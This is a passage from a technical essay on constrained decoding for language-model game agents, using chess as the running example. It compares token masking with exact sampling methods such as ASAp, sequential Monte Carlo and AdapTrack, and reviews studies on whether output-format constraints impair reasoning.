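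An agent can also perform better if it trains with a shield in place. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents that trained with a preemptive shield and agents that received a post-posed shield only after training. Neither group had an unsafe run in tests. However, the shield could reduce performance more for the agents that had trained without it, because their strategies might depend on actions that it then blocked.

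### What a mask leaves out of the record

A validator logs illegal attempts, which can reveal errors in the engine as well as in the model's choices. A mask prevents those attempts, so there is nothing to log. If an engine wrongly forbids *en passant*, a validator's log will show the same capture failing repeatedly, and someone may notice.

Logging the feasible mass, $\alpha$, recovers part of this evidence and also measures how far the mask moves the model from its own probabilities. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, masking turns the probability $p_v$ of each one into $q_v = p_v/\alpha$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then

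$$\sum_{v \in A} q_v \log \frac{q_v}{p_v} = \log \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

This is zero when the model gives all its probability to allowed tokens, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses the same quantity to bound how much a constraint can lower the model's average score, so the largest possible loss shrinks as the feasible mass rises.

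In the earlier masking example, the feasible mass fell to 0.4 after "N". The model could have been about to write an illegal move, or a legal move in the wrong format, such as "Knight to f3". If the program also stores the most likely blocked token, it can help distinguish these cases. Here that token is "c", which suggests the illegal move Nc3.

Zhang used a version of this measure during training, adding up the probability of the rejected tokens among the 32 most likely. With limited training data, this total fell from 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training. A designer could track it in a deployed agent, where a sudden rise might mean that the agent has reached unfamiliar states. A designer could also run the model without a mask on a small sample of turns and count the illegal answers without executing any of them.

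### When the legal list reveals hidden information

In Kriegspiel, a form of chess, players cannot see each other's pieces, and an umpire who sees both sides rules on every attempted move. An illegal move has no effect and the player tries again, according to *Available games*, the catalogue of OpenSpiel, a library of games for research. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021) notes that players learn about the opposing pieces only from captures, announcements of check and illegal attempts.

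A list of the truly legal moves would therefore reveal information about Black's position. Suppose White has a bishop on f1 and no other white pieces on the diagonal from e2 to a6. If the list includes bishop moves to e2, d3 and c4 but not to b5, a black piece must be on c4. White would normally have to try a move to learn this, but the list reveals the umpire's answer to every possible attempt at once. A mask that hides the list leaks less, but it replaces the failed attempt with another move, so White never receives the refusal that the rules entitle it to.

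The solution is to build the list only from what the player knows. If $I$ is the set of positions consistent with the player's observations, the program can offer

$$A(I) = \bigcup_{s \in I} L(s)$$

which contains every move that is legal in at least one of those positions. The umpire then acts as the validator. Offering only the moves that are legal in all of the positions would prevent illegal attempts without revealing anything, but it would rule out most long moves across unseen squares.

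Whether a list of legal moves reveals hidden information depends on the game's rules. In dark chess, players see every square their own pieces can move to. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) points out that they always know their exact legal moves, so the list reveals nothing new. In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, players often cannot tell whether a move is legal. *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2024) explains that a piece sliding into an unseen enemy piece captures it and stops there, while other illegal attempts become a pass. *MAPLE* (2026), which trains agents for a version of Go with hidden stones, records the points where the referee refused a move and gives them to the agent. A mask based on the true board would remove that information.

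In Gao and colleagues' Werewolf system, only the engine stores the secret roles, and each agent receives only its permitted actions and the events its role may see. Error messages and fallback moves need the same care. The message "A bishop on c7 is in the way" is useful in ordinary chess, but in Kriegspiel, where players can't see their opponent's pieces, it reveals hidden information. A fallback move from an engine that sees the whole board would also use information the player doesn't have.

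## Whether blocking tokens distorts the model's preferences among legal moves

Masking guarantees that a finished move is legal, but it can change which legal move the model plays. A mask blocks an illegal move only at the token where it becomes illegal. By then, the model has already written tokens that may have been likely only because they begin the illegal move, and it has to finish with a legal move that starts the same way.

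### Two distributions over the same legal moves

The standard for comparison is the true conditional distribution, which is the model's own probabilities for complete legal moves, rescaled to sum to one. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the move $a$ and then stops. If $m$ is the legal mass and $L$ the legal list, then

$$P_L(a) = \frac{P(a)}{m}, \qquad m = \sum_{b \in L} P(b)$$

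Renormalizing over complete legal moves divides each move's probability by the same number, so a move that the model would write six times as often as another stays six times as likely.

Suppose White has only two legal moves, Nf3 and Rd1. The model begins with "N" with probability 0.6 and with "R" with probability 0.4. After "N", it gives "f3" a probability of 0.1 and the rest to illegal knight moves such as Nc3. After "R", it gives "d1" a probability of 0.9.

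| | Nf3 | Rd1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| True conditional distribution | 14% | 86% |
| Sampling under a mask | 60% | 40% |
| Greedy decoding under a mask | 100% | 0% |

The mask allows both "N" and "R" because each begins a legal move. After "N", it allows only "f3", so rescaling raises the probability of "f3" from 0.1 to 1. Nf3 therefore receives all the probability that the model had given to illegal knight moves. Greedy decoding always picks "N" and then plays Nf3, although the unconstrained model would write Rd1 six times as often as Nf3.

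The same thing can happen in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the PyTorch 2.0 function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gave 57% of its probability to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Under a mask, `matrix_power` became the most likely answer, at 58%, while the correct function stayed at about 20%. The mask had allowed "matrix" because several existing functions begin that way, and blocked "rank" only after the model had written "matrix_".

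A chess mask could make a similar substitution. In the casual game described earlier, ChatGPT-5 tried to play the illegal Rxe7+. If it had written "Rx" under a mask, it could have ended up playing Rxc7, which gives up a rook for a bishop.

### How feasible mass changes a move's share

At every step, masking divides the chosen token's probability by the feasible mass. For a move $a$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, let $\alpha_i(a)$ be the feasible mass just before token $t_i$. The probability of the whole move under a mask is then

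$$Q(a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})}{\alpha_i(a)} = \frac{P(a)}{\alpha_1(a)\,\alpha_2(a) \cdots \alpha_n(a)}$$

as *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* derives. In the example, this gives $0.06/(1 \times 0.1) = 0.6$ for Nf3 and $0.36/(1 \times 0.9) = 0.4$ for Rd1. The true conditional distribution would divide both by 0.42.

For two legal moves $a$ and $b$, the ratio is

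$$\frac{Q(a)}{Q(b)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} \cdot \frac{\prod_i \alpha_i(b)}{\prod_i \alpha_i(a)}$$

Masking therefore favours whichever of two moves has the lower product of feasible masses across its tokens. The steps they share cancel out, so only the steps after they diverge can change their relative probabilities. Masking matches the true conditional distribution exactly when this product is the same for every legal move, in which case it equals $m$.

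Low feasible mass does not by itself distort the choice. If the legal ending had a probability of 0.1 after both "N" and "R", the model would give the two complete moves probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, so the correct shares would be 60% and 40%, the same as under the mask.

The divergence $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the previous section can be misleading here, because it compares masking with the unconstrained model. Adding it up over the steps and averaging over the moves that the mask produces gives $0.6\log(1/0.1) + 0.4\log(1/0.9) \approx 1.424$ in the example. Part of this is unavoidable, since any method that plays only legal moves has to remove the probability of illegal ones. The remainder measures the distortion among legal moves:

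$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_L) = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) - \log\frac{1}{m}$$

With $\log(1/0.42) \approx 0.868$, the distortion is about 0.556. It would be zero if both endings had probability 0.1, even though the mask would then remove 90% of the model's probability.

This also applies to an example in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, in which the answer to an algebra problem must appear inside a JSON object. The model tends to answer in a sentence, so it gives the opening bracket and the field name very little probability. Every permitted answer begins with those tokens, so their feasible masses cancel. If the answer is a single token, masking samples almost exactly from the true conditional distribution, and a more faithful sampler would hardly help. The difficulty is that the model has to answer after an unusual beginning, which the paper addresses by letting it draft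 an answer freely first.

Masking can also distort probabilities when some first tokens have more legal endings than others, even if the model has no preferences. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar that permits 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. If the model gives both digits equal probability at every step, each legal string should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because it is the only legal string that begins with 0. Similarly, if only one knight move is legal in a chess position, it can get all the probability of "N", while many legal rook moves share the probability of "R".

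### Looking ahead to the end of the move

The exact correction takes account of how likely each token is to lead to a legal move. Let $h(u)$ be the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from the partial text $u$, ends with a legal move. The probability that the next token is $v$ and that the move then ends legally is $p(v \mid u)\,h(uv)$. Dividing by the total probability of a legal ending gives

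$$P_L(v \mid u) = p(v \mid u)\,\frac{h(uv)}{h(u)}$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.1 after "N", 0.9 after "R" and 0.42 at the start. The corrected probability of "N" is therefore $0.6 \times 0.1/0.42$, or 14%, and that of "R" is 86%.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this probability of a legal ending "expected future grammaticality". Alpay and Senturk describe the same correction as a Doob $h$-transform, a standard method in probability theory for conditioning a random process on a later event.

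Ordinary masking in effect replaces $h(uv)$ with 1 whenever a legal ending is possible, however unlikely. Alpay and Senturk prove that a masked step is exact only if $h$ is the same for every allowed token, and that the divergence at one step is at most $\log(h_{\max}/h_{\min})$, where $h_{\max}$ and $h_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values of $h$ among the allowed tokens. In the example, this bound is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, about four times the actual divergence of 0.556. The bound is most useful when the values of $h$ are close together.

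Computing $h$ exactly requires the probability of every legal way to continue the text. If an answer has 20 tokens left and the grammar allows about 50 at each step, it has roughly $10^{34}$ possible continuations. A parser can group texts that leave it in the same state, because they have the same legal endings, but a language model's probabilities depend on the whole text so far, so two texts in the same group can have different values of $h$. The calculation is therefore intractable for most large grammars, even when sampling from the model and checking a finished answer are easy.

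### Learning from several samples

One solution is to estimate $h$ from answers that the model has already written. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that does this, called adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp). ASAp initially treats every allowed token as certain to lead to a legal answer, so it draws its first sample in the same way as ordinary masking. After each sample, it lowers its estimates according to how much probability the mask blocked.

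Suppose the first sample is Nf3. The program has found that 90% of the probability after "N" leads to illegal moves, so it lowers $h(\text{N})$ to 0.1. For the next sample, "N" has a weight of 0.06 and "R" still has 0.4, so their probabilities are 13% and 87%. Once a sample has also started with "R", the estimates are exact.

Park and colleagues found that the method's answers often had a higher probability under the original model than the answers masking produced. But the method needs repeated samples from the same prompt. An agent normally plays one move and then faces a new position, and if it plays its first sample, the method has no effect.

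The estimates can also improve slowly. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well if a few errors account for most of the probability of an illegal output. When many errors are possible, ASAp has to discover each one, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Li and colleagues reran ASAp with 2,000 samples per problem on most of their tasks. On average, its distribution was slightly further from the target than ordinary masking's, although it was clearly closer in a test based on the binary-digit example.

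Sequential Monte Carlo generates several answers in parallel. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) proposed it for language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) developed it for code and other structured text in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. At each step, the program extends every partial answer, called a particle, with illegal tokens masked, and multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability the model gave to the legal tokens. It periodically resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, so high-weight answers tend to be copied and low-weight ones dropped.

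With ten particles in the chess example, about six will start with "N" and four with "R". At the next token, the weights fall to 0.1 for each "N" and 0.9 for each "R". The totals are 0.6 and 3.6, which give the correct shares of 14% and 86%. The split between letters varies from run to run, so the result is approximate, but it approaches the true conditional distribution as the number of particles grows. With only one particle, the method is the same as ordinary masking.

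Loula and colleagues tested this method on four tasks: writing data-science code, writing database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. With it, small open models outperformed models more than eight times as large. It also did better than methods that apply the constraints only to finished answers, while using a fifth to a tenth as many particles. The weights also included checks too slow to run on every token, such as whether partial code runs correctly on a test case. The gains therefore came partly from correcting the mask and partly from this extra information.

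### Going back to an earlier token

AdapTrack, which Li and colleagues propose for the matrix example, can replace tokens the model has already written. When the mask blocks a large share of the probability, the program recalculates how likely each earlier token should have been. It then keeps each one with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one, and otherwise replaces it.

The model wrote "matrix" with a probability of 60.46%. Once the mask rules out `matrix_rank`, that probability should be about 0.55%. The program therefore keeps "matrix" with probability $0.55/60.46$, about 0.9%, and usually goes back to try another beginning, such as "linalg".

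When the program in the chess example writes "N" and finds that only 10% of the endings are legal, it lowers the probability of "N" from 60% to 13%. It then keeps "N" about 22% of the time and otherwise switches to "R". It makes similar corrections after "R", and across all possible routes it chooses Nf3 exactly 14% of the time and Rd1 86%. For the general case, Li and colleagues prove only that the answers the program has explored keep their correct relative probabilities.

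To test this, they collected 419 functions that exist under a short name in version 1 of the TensorFlow library and only under a longer name in version 2. The mask had the list of valid names for the version in use, but the model could not tell which version that was. They also used 1,000 code files from GitHub, along with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. These are the results for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, one of four small models:

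| Task | Correct with no mask | With a mask | With AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1 names | 61.6% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| TensorFlow 2 names | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Code from GitHub | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

The largest gain came on a task designed to produce this problem, where the model usually preferred a name that the mask would block. Gains were smaller on the ordinary programming tasks. Another model, StarCoder2 7B, solved 56.7% of MBPP without a mask, 52.1% with one and 54.4% with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to limitations of the program that checks the code, which better sampling cannot fix.

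Backtracking also made AdapTrack run the model more often than ordinary masking did, by about 20% on the version 1 names and 60% on the version 2 names. Capping backtracking at two to eight tokens, depending on the task, preserved most of the benefit.

### Predicting whether an answer will end legally

A program can avoid much of the repeated sampling if it can estimate $h$ with little computation. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) estimate it by training a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model is a much simpler text generator that moves between a fixed number of internal states. Its next token depends only on its current state, so the program can combine the hidden Markov model with a finite automaton for the constraint and calculate the probability of a legal ending by working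 backwards from the end.

The hidden Markov model only approximates the language model, so its estimates of $h$ are inexact. Dang and colleagues therefore use them to guide the particles in sequential Monte Carlo, where the weights can correct the errors. On function calls, database queries and sentences that had to include given keywords, the method approached the target distribution with significantly fewer particles than ordinary masking did. The method also blocks tokens that leave no room to finish within the length limit.

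SHIM, the method Özgü and colleagues propose, uses information the masking program already has. The parser's state shows which part of the grammar the answer has reached, and a second state tracks the characters of an unfinished word or symbol. For each grammar, Özgü and colleagues had the language model write 1,000 answers without a mask. They then trained a small model to predict, from the two states and the next token, whether an answer would end up valid. During decoding, the program multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction.

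They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The table shows averages over the 14 published results, with lower divergence meaning a closer match to the true conditional distribution:

| Method | Average divergence | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 0.165 | 3.0 s |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.6 s |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.6 s |
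| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.5 s |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.5 s |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did nearly as well as the neural network. It was also slightly faster than ordinary masking, perhaps because it avoided beginnings that force a long answer. ASAp might have done better with more samples, but Özgü and colleagues limited the number because the method was already slow.

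There is less evidence about larger grammars. The logistic regression gave a closer match than masking on three of four database queries and a worse one on the fourth, which had to combine two tables. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single answer with the full database grammar.

Another option is to retrain the model to work well under a mask. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) rewards answers to which the original model assigns high probability and which contain enough information to reconstruct the input. After training, the model needs only ordinary greedy masking. On translation into written sign-language notation, classification of scientific abstracts and name recognition, it scored 9.8 points higher on average than the original model under the same mask. The training deliberately changes the model's preferences, so it does not restore the original model's true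 conditional distribution.

These last two methods suit a grammar that many requests share. SHIM needs 1,000 sample answers and up to five minutes of training for each grammar, and GrammarRL requires retraining if the grammar changes. Neither would be practical for a list of chess moves that is valid for only one turn.

### Exact results for a short list

These approximations are unnecessary when the list of legal moves is short. The system can score the full text of every legal move, rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and sample from the result. This gives the true conditional distribution in a single round, however little probability the model assigns to legal moves in total. In the example, the highest-scoring move is Rd1.

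Scoring thirty legal moves of up to four tokens each requires at most 120 token probabilities, plus those of the end markers. The program already has the full text of each move, so it can process the moves together instead of generating them one token at a time. It can also use the results to calculate $h$ throughout the prefix tree. At each node, $h$ is the sum, over the allowed next tokens, of the token's probability times $h$ at the node it leads to.

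For the result to be exact, each move's score must include the end marker. Otherwise, the score for "O-O" would include the probability of "O-O-O". If the model can split a move into tokens in several ways, the move's probability is the sum over all of them, so scoring only the usual split slightly understates it. Normalising scores by length produces a different distribution.

Drawing complete answers until one is legal is also exact. As the number of tries in the previous section's validator formula grows without limit, the fallback term goes to zero and each legal move's probability approaches $P(a)/m$, which is $P_L(a)$. Dang and colleagues call this the simplest unbiased method, although it becomes impractical when legal answers are rare. Checking moves afterwards preserves the model's preferences only if the tries are independent draws from the same prompt and their number is unlimited.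 A typical validator meets neither condition, because it adds an error message after each failure and eventually plays a fallback action.

Scoring and retrying can also give different results when the model reasons first. Suppose the model misreads the board 60% of the time and then proposes a legal move with probability 0.1. The other 40% of the time, it reads the board correctly and proposes a legal move with probability 0.9. If the legal moves are scored after the reasoning, 60% of the moves played are based on a misreading. Retrying the whole answer, including the reasoning, whenever the move is illegal reduces this to 14%, because it discards most of the answers based on a misreading.

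Both results are true conditional distributions, but only scoring keeps the reasoning fixed. Retrying seems preferable if illegal moves are usually a sign of bad reasoning, although each retry requires the model to reason again.

### Whether the model's preferences are worth preserving

The legal mass limits how much masking can distort the choice. Feasible masses are never above 1, so dividing by them cannot lower a move's probability. For every legal move,

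$$Q(a) \ge P(a) = m\,P_L(a)$$

No legal move can therefore lose more than a fraction $1-m$ of its correct share, so masking can shift a total probability of at most $1-m$ from some legal moves to others. In the example, it shifts 46 percentage points from Rd1 to Nf3, and the limit is 58 points.

For a model that rarely breaks the rules, this effect is tiny. On the chess leaderboard described earlier, 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves were legal on the first attempt. If the model also assigns an average of 99.5% of its probability to legal moves, applying a mask to the final move would shift at most about half a percentage point of probability on average. The shift could be larger in an unfamiliar position where the model assigns less probability to legal moves.

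Distortion can be much larger in small models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding the list of legal moves to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's legal rate from 9.8% to 96.2%, which would lower the upper limit on the average shift from about 90 percentage points to about 4. Adding the list is simpler than any of the sampling repairs, but it may also change the model's preferences.

An exact sampler reproduces the model's preferences among legal moves, including the mistaken ones. If Nf3 is the better move in the example, masking does better by accident, because it selects Nf3 60% of the time, while sampling from the true conditional distribution selects it only 14% of the time. Exact sampling improves play only if the model tends to give better legal moves a higher probability.

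The TensorFlow tests suggest that this condition can hold. The model often ranked the correct function highest among the valid ones, but masking prevented it from writing that function. Loula and colleagues also found that the methods closest to the target distribution performed best on their tasks. Because the target included their extra checks, this result supports combining the model's preferences with other information more than using the preferences alone.

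Tuccio and colleagues' results are less favourable. On the sign-language task with a one-billion-parameter model, greedy masking scored 0.339 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sampler that corrected for the mask scored 0.302 and sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236, although both generated about ten times as much text. On the name-recognition task, the sampler scored 0.511 and sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.578, compared with 0.434 for greedy masking. Both methods also used additional scoring rules, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of fidelity.

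In another experiment, they trained the same small model only to give answers to which the original model assigned high probability. Its score for classifying abstracts fell from 0.384 to 0.288. A model's most probable valid answers can therefore be worse than those greedy masking produces.

A language model that plays chess poorly may have few preferences among legal moves worth preserving. A sampler that reproduced those preferences more faithfully could not give a model such as Qwen3-8B the chess knowledge it lacks.

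These repairs were developed for code, database queries and language tasks, and their published tests do not measure the effect on play. Ma and Hu's chess games do not measure it either, because nearly all the unmasked games ended with an illegal move. A direct test would have one model choose moves in the same positions twice, first by sampling under a mask and then by sampling from its exact scores for all legal moves. Stockfish could then estimate how much each choice lowered the chance of winning. The most informative positions would be those where the model gives legal moves little total probability, because masking can change little in the others.

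## Whether constraints make the model reason worse

Language models do much of their reasoning in the text they write, and a constraint that allows only a legal move leaves no room for it. Reasoning first can improve the model's preferences among moves, so a constraint may do more harm by preventing that reasoning than by distorting the probabilities. Even a sampler that caused no distortion would only reproduce the preferences the model had when it started to write its move.

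### Working in text

To see that Rxe7+ was illegal in the casual game against Stockfish, a player had to follow the rook from a7 through b7 to c7 and notice the bishop there. A model that can write freely may check these squares one at a time, writing down each result so that the network can use it when computing the next token. Under a mask that permits only legal moves, the first token must begin a move, so the network has to do all of this checking internally before it writes anything.

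The network passes each token through the same fixed number of layers, so writing more tokens gives it more steps of computation and a place to store intermediate results. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) formalize this observation as a theorem about tasks with a finite list of possible answers.

Their example is the question of whether a path leads from one given point to another on a map of points joined by one-way arrows. If the mask allows only "0" or "1", the model must answer in a single token. Earlier researchers had shown that, under certain assumptions about numerical precision, one such step is no more powerful than a family of circuits called $TC^0$, whose depth stays the same however long the input is. The path question is among the hardest problems in a class called $NL$. Unless $TC^0$ equals $NL$, which most experts doubt, no model of this kind can answer the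 question correctly for maps of every size. Allowing more answers doesn't help if the list is finite, because the longest answer still has a fixed number of tokens.

The limit disappears if the model can write its working first. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, some transformer can simulate $t(n)$ steps of the machine by writing $t(n)$ tokens. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar $G$ for the answer to

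$$G_a \to R\,G$$

where $R$ produces the reasoning. In chess, $G$ would be the list of legal moves. The text now has room for working, and whatever follows the working is still a legal move.

The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas a chessboard always has 64 squares, so it does not show that any particular position is too hard to judge in one step. Its positive half is that a suitable transformer exists, but a trained model may not have learned to reason that way. The same limit applies to an unmasked model that answers immediately, so a mask is responsible only if it applies from the first token and leaves the model no room to write out its working. Decision models have the same difficulty, which may be why Jev did no better than guessing on Gan and colleagues' longer chains of statements.

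### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic test, compared answers in ordinary prose with answers in a structured format, such as JSON, produced in three ways. The model answered in prose and converted the answer in a second step, followed an instruction to use the format, or ran in JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON. The format had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Tam and colleagues used nine variants of each prompt because small changes in wording can affect the results. Another language model extracted the final answers.

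The five models did worse on reasoning tasks as the restrictions became stricter, with some exceptions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, much of the loss came from prescribing the fields, rather than from asking for JSON:

| Model | Correct in prose | In JSON of any layout | In JSON with prescribed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
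| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode did about as well as prose in most cases and sometimes better. It clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes in selecting one. Choosing a move from a list resembles these tasks in form, although finding a good move may take as much reasoning as a mathematics problem.

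The makers of the Outlines library disputed the study's prompts and parsing in a reply, *Say What You Mean*. They have a commercial interest in constrained decoding, but readers can judge both objections using Tam and colleagues' own figures.

Parsing errors explain some of the losses. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on GSM8K had parsing errors, as did 23% of Llama 3 8B's. Repairing such answers with a second request raised the scores. But only 0.1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON answers had parsing errors, and its accuracy still fell by 27 percentage points. On another task, joining the last letters of several words, Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower in JSON, though almost none of its answers had parsing errors.

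The objection to the prompts is stronger. On the last-letters task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response. By the time it wrote its reasoning, the answer was already fixed. JSON mode guaranteed valid JSON but did not control the order of the fields, which a stricter mask could have done. Tam and colleagues later tested such a mask on GPT-4o mini, using a service that guarantees output in a given schema (a description of the required fields):

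| Task | Prose | Format instruction | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The enforced schema was the strictest of these restrictions, yet it scored higher than the instruction and JSON mode on all three tasks. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between prompts, but they are evidence against the study's general conclusion that stricter constraints do more harm. Prose still scored highest on two tasks. The original experiments therefore showed that a format can make reasoning worse, but they did not separate the effect of the mask from the effects of the instruction and the order of the fields.

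### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran the same prompts with and without masking to separate the effect of the format instruction from the effect of the mask. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The formats they show put a section for reasoning before the answer, so the models could reason first, but only inside the format.

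Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared with the format instruction alone, and in the other three only with masking. Masking raised the share of validly formatted answers from 56% to 92% without improving accuracy, so invalid formatting was not the main cause of the wrong answers.

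The instruction seems to do harm partly by changing how much the models write. Formatted answers were shorter than free ones in 71% of comparisons, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free text became wrong most often when their length changed most, whether they got longer or shorter. This pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask.

Without a mask, the newer commercial models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did about as well in a required format as in free text, or slightly better, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. But an XML mask lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics problems by 59 points, because the model often filled the answer field with a statement that it would solve the problem. The same model did well under a JSON mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output concentrated on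 JSON, so good results in one format may not carry over to another.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* attributes the drop in performance to the mask instead. It compares the same stages on 500 competition mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and masking lowered them by a further 9 to 28 points.

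Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Masked answers appear to have counted only if they were correct and valid, while unmasked answers only had to be correct. In a separate run with four of the models, 91% to 98% of the masked answers were valid, so this difference can account for only a few points in most cases. Lee and colleagues also found that automatic matching missed correct mathematical answers inside formatted text, which made the loss look larger. They therefore used a language model to judge these answers.

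Masking also caused losses larger than their 1.6-point average in the most comparable cases. On mathematics problems in JSON, it increased SmolLM3-3B's loss from 11.9 to 22.8 points and Qwen3-8B's from 9.1 to 15.6. The two papers therefore disagree less about small models writing mathematics in JSON than their overall conclusions suggest. The average is a poor guide to how much a mask will reduce a particular small model's performance in a particular format.

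### When the problem is already hard

How much a format lowers accuracy also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested four commercial models on easy and hard problems. On GSM8K, a long JSON schema changed accuracy by at most four points. On the hardest level of a competition mathematics set, it reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini's from 62.3% to 34.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at about 89%.

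The JSON prompt was also much longer than the ordinary one, which could have confused the models. Fan therefore wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis without a format. Haiku scored 80.7% and GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7% on this prompt, so most of each model's drop in score came from the format.

Haiku lost accuracy mainly because it ran out of tokens. Its JSON answers reached the 2,048-token limit 49% of the time, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy back to 84%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and barely improved with a higher one. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of fields, brackets and quotation marks competes with solving the problem.

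Two further experiments come closer to an agent that must output only a move. In one, Fan asked for JSON containing just the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56% to 17%, and adding a field for reasoning raised it to 59%. The other three models changed by about five points or less, but they may have written their working before the JSON, because the prompt requested the format but did not enforce it. In the other experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to submit its answer through a function call, which is how agents use other programs. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 10% because it usually filled in the function's fields without reasoning first. When the call was optional, it rarely made one and scored 57%. A chess agent that must call a "make move" function at once faces much the same constraint.

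Even a strong model may be less accurate on difficult problems when answering in JSON. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that was not statistically significant by itself. With hidden reasoning before the answer, it solved 94.7% in JSON.

Sonnet's apparent immunity to the long schema is also uncertain. In a later repetition, it scored 60% and 63% with that schema, compared with 93% in the experiment's original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the commercial service, but outsiders cannot verify this. The study tested instructions, JSON modes and function calls, but not masks built from a grammar.

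Fan cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They suggested that other differences between experiments may have produced the effects reported earlier. The small changes Fan reports on GSM8K are consistent with that result. Both findings are compatible with large losses on a minority of tasks, particularly where a model is already close to failing.

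### Reasoning first and masking the move

The simplest way to preserve the model's written reasoning is to apply the mask only to the final answer. CRANE, a method from Banerjee and colleagues, switches the mask on and off at markers in the text, much as XGrammar-2 does at the tags around tool calls. A chess agent would reason in prose until it wrote an opening marker. A mask built from the list of legal moves would then apply until the closing marker.

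The original method turns the mask back on whenever the model opens another marked passage. This suits mathematics, where intermediate formulas follow the same grammar as the final one. In chess, it could block the model from writing a move it plans for later, because that move may not be legal yet. A chess agent should therefore use the markers only for the move it is about to play.

Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on word problems with variables in place of numbers, so each answer was a formula. The mask admitted only well-formed formulas that used the problem's own variables. The table shows averages of the published results:

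| Method | Correct | Valid formulas | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, no mask | 27.0% | 86.0% | 38 |
| Answer at once, with a mask | 28.3% | 96.2% | 26 |
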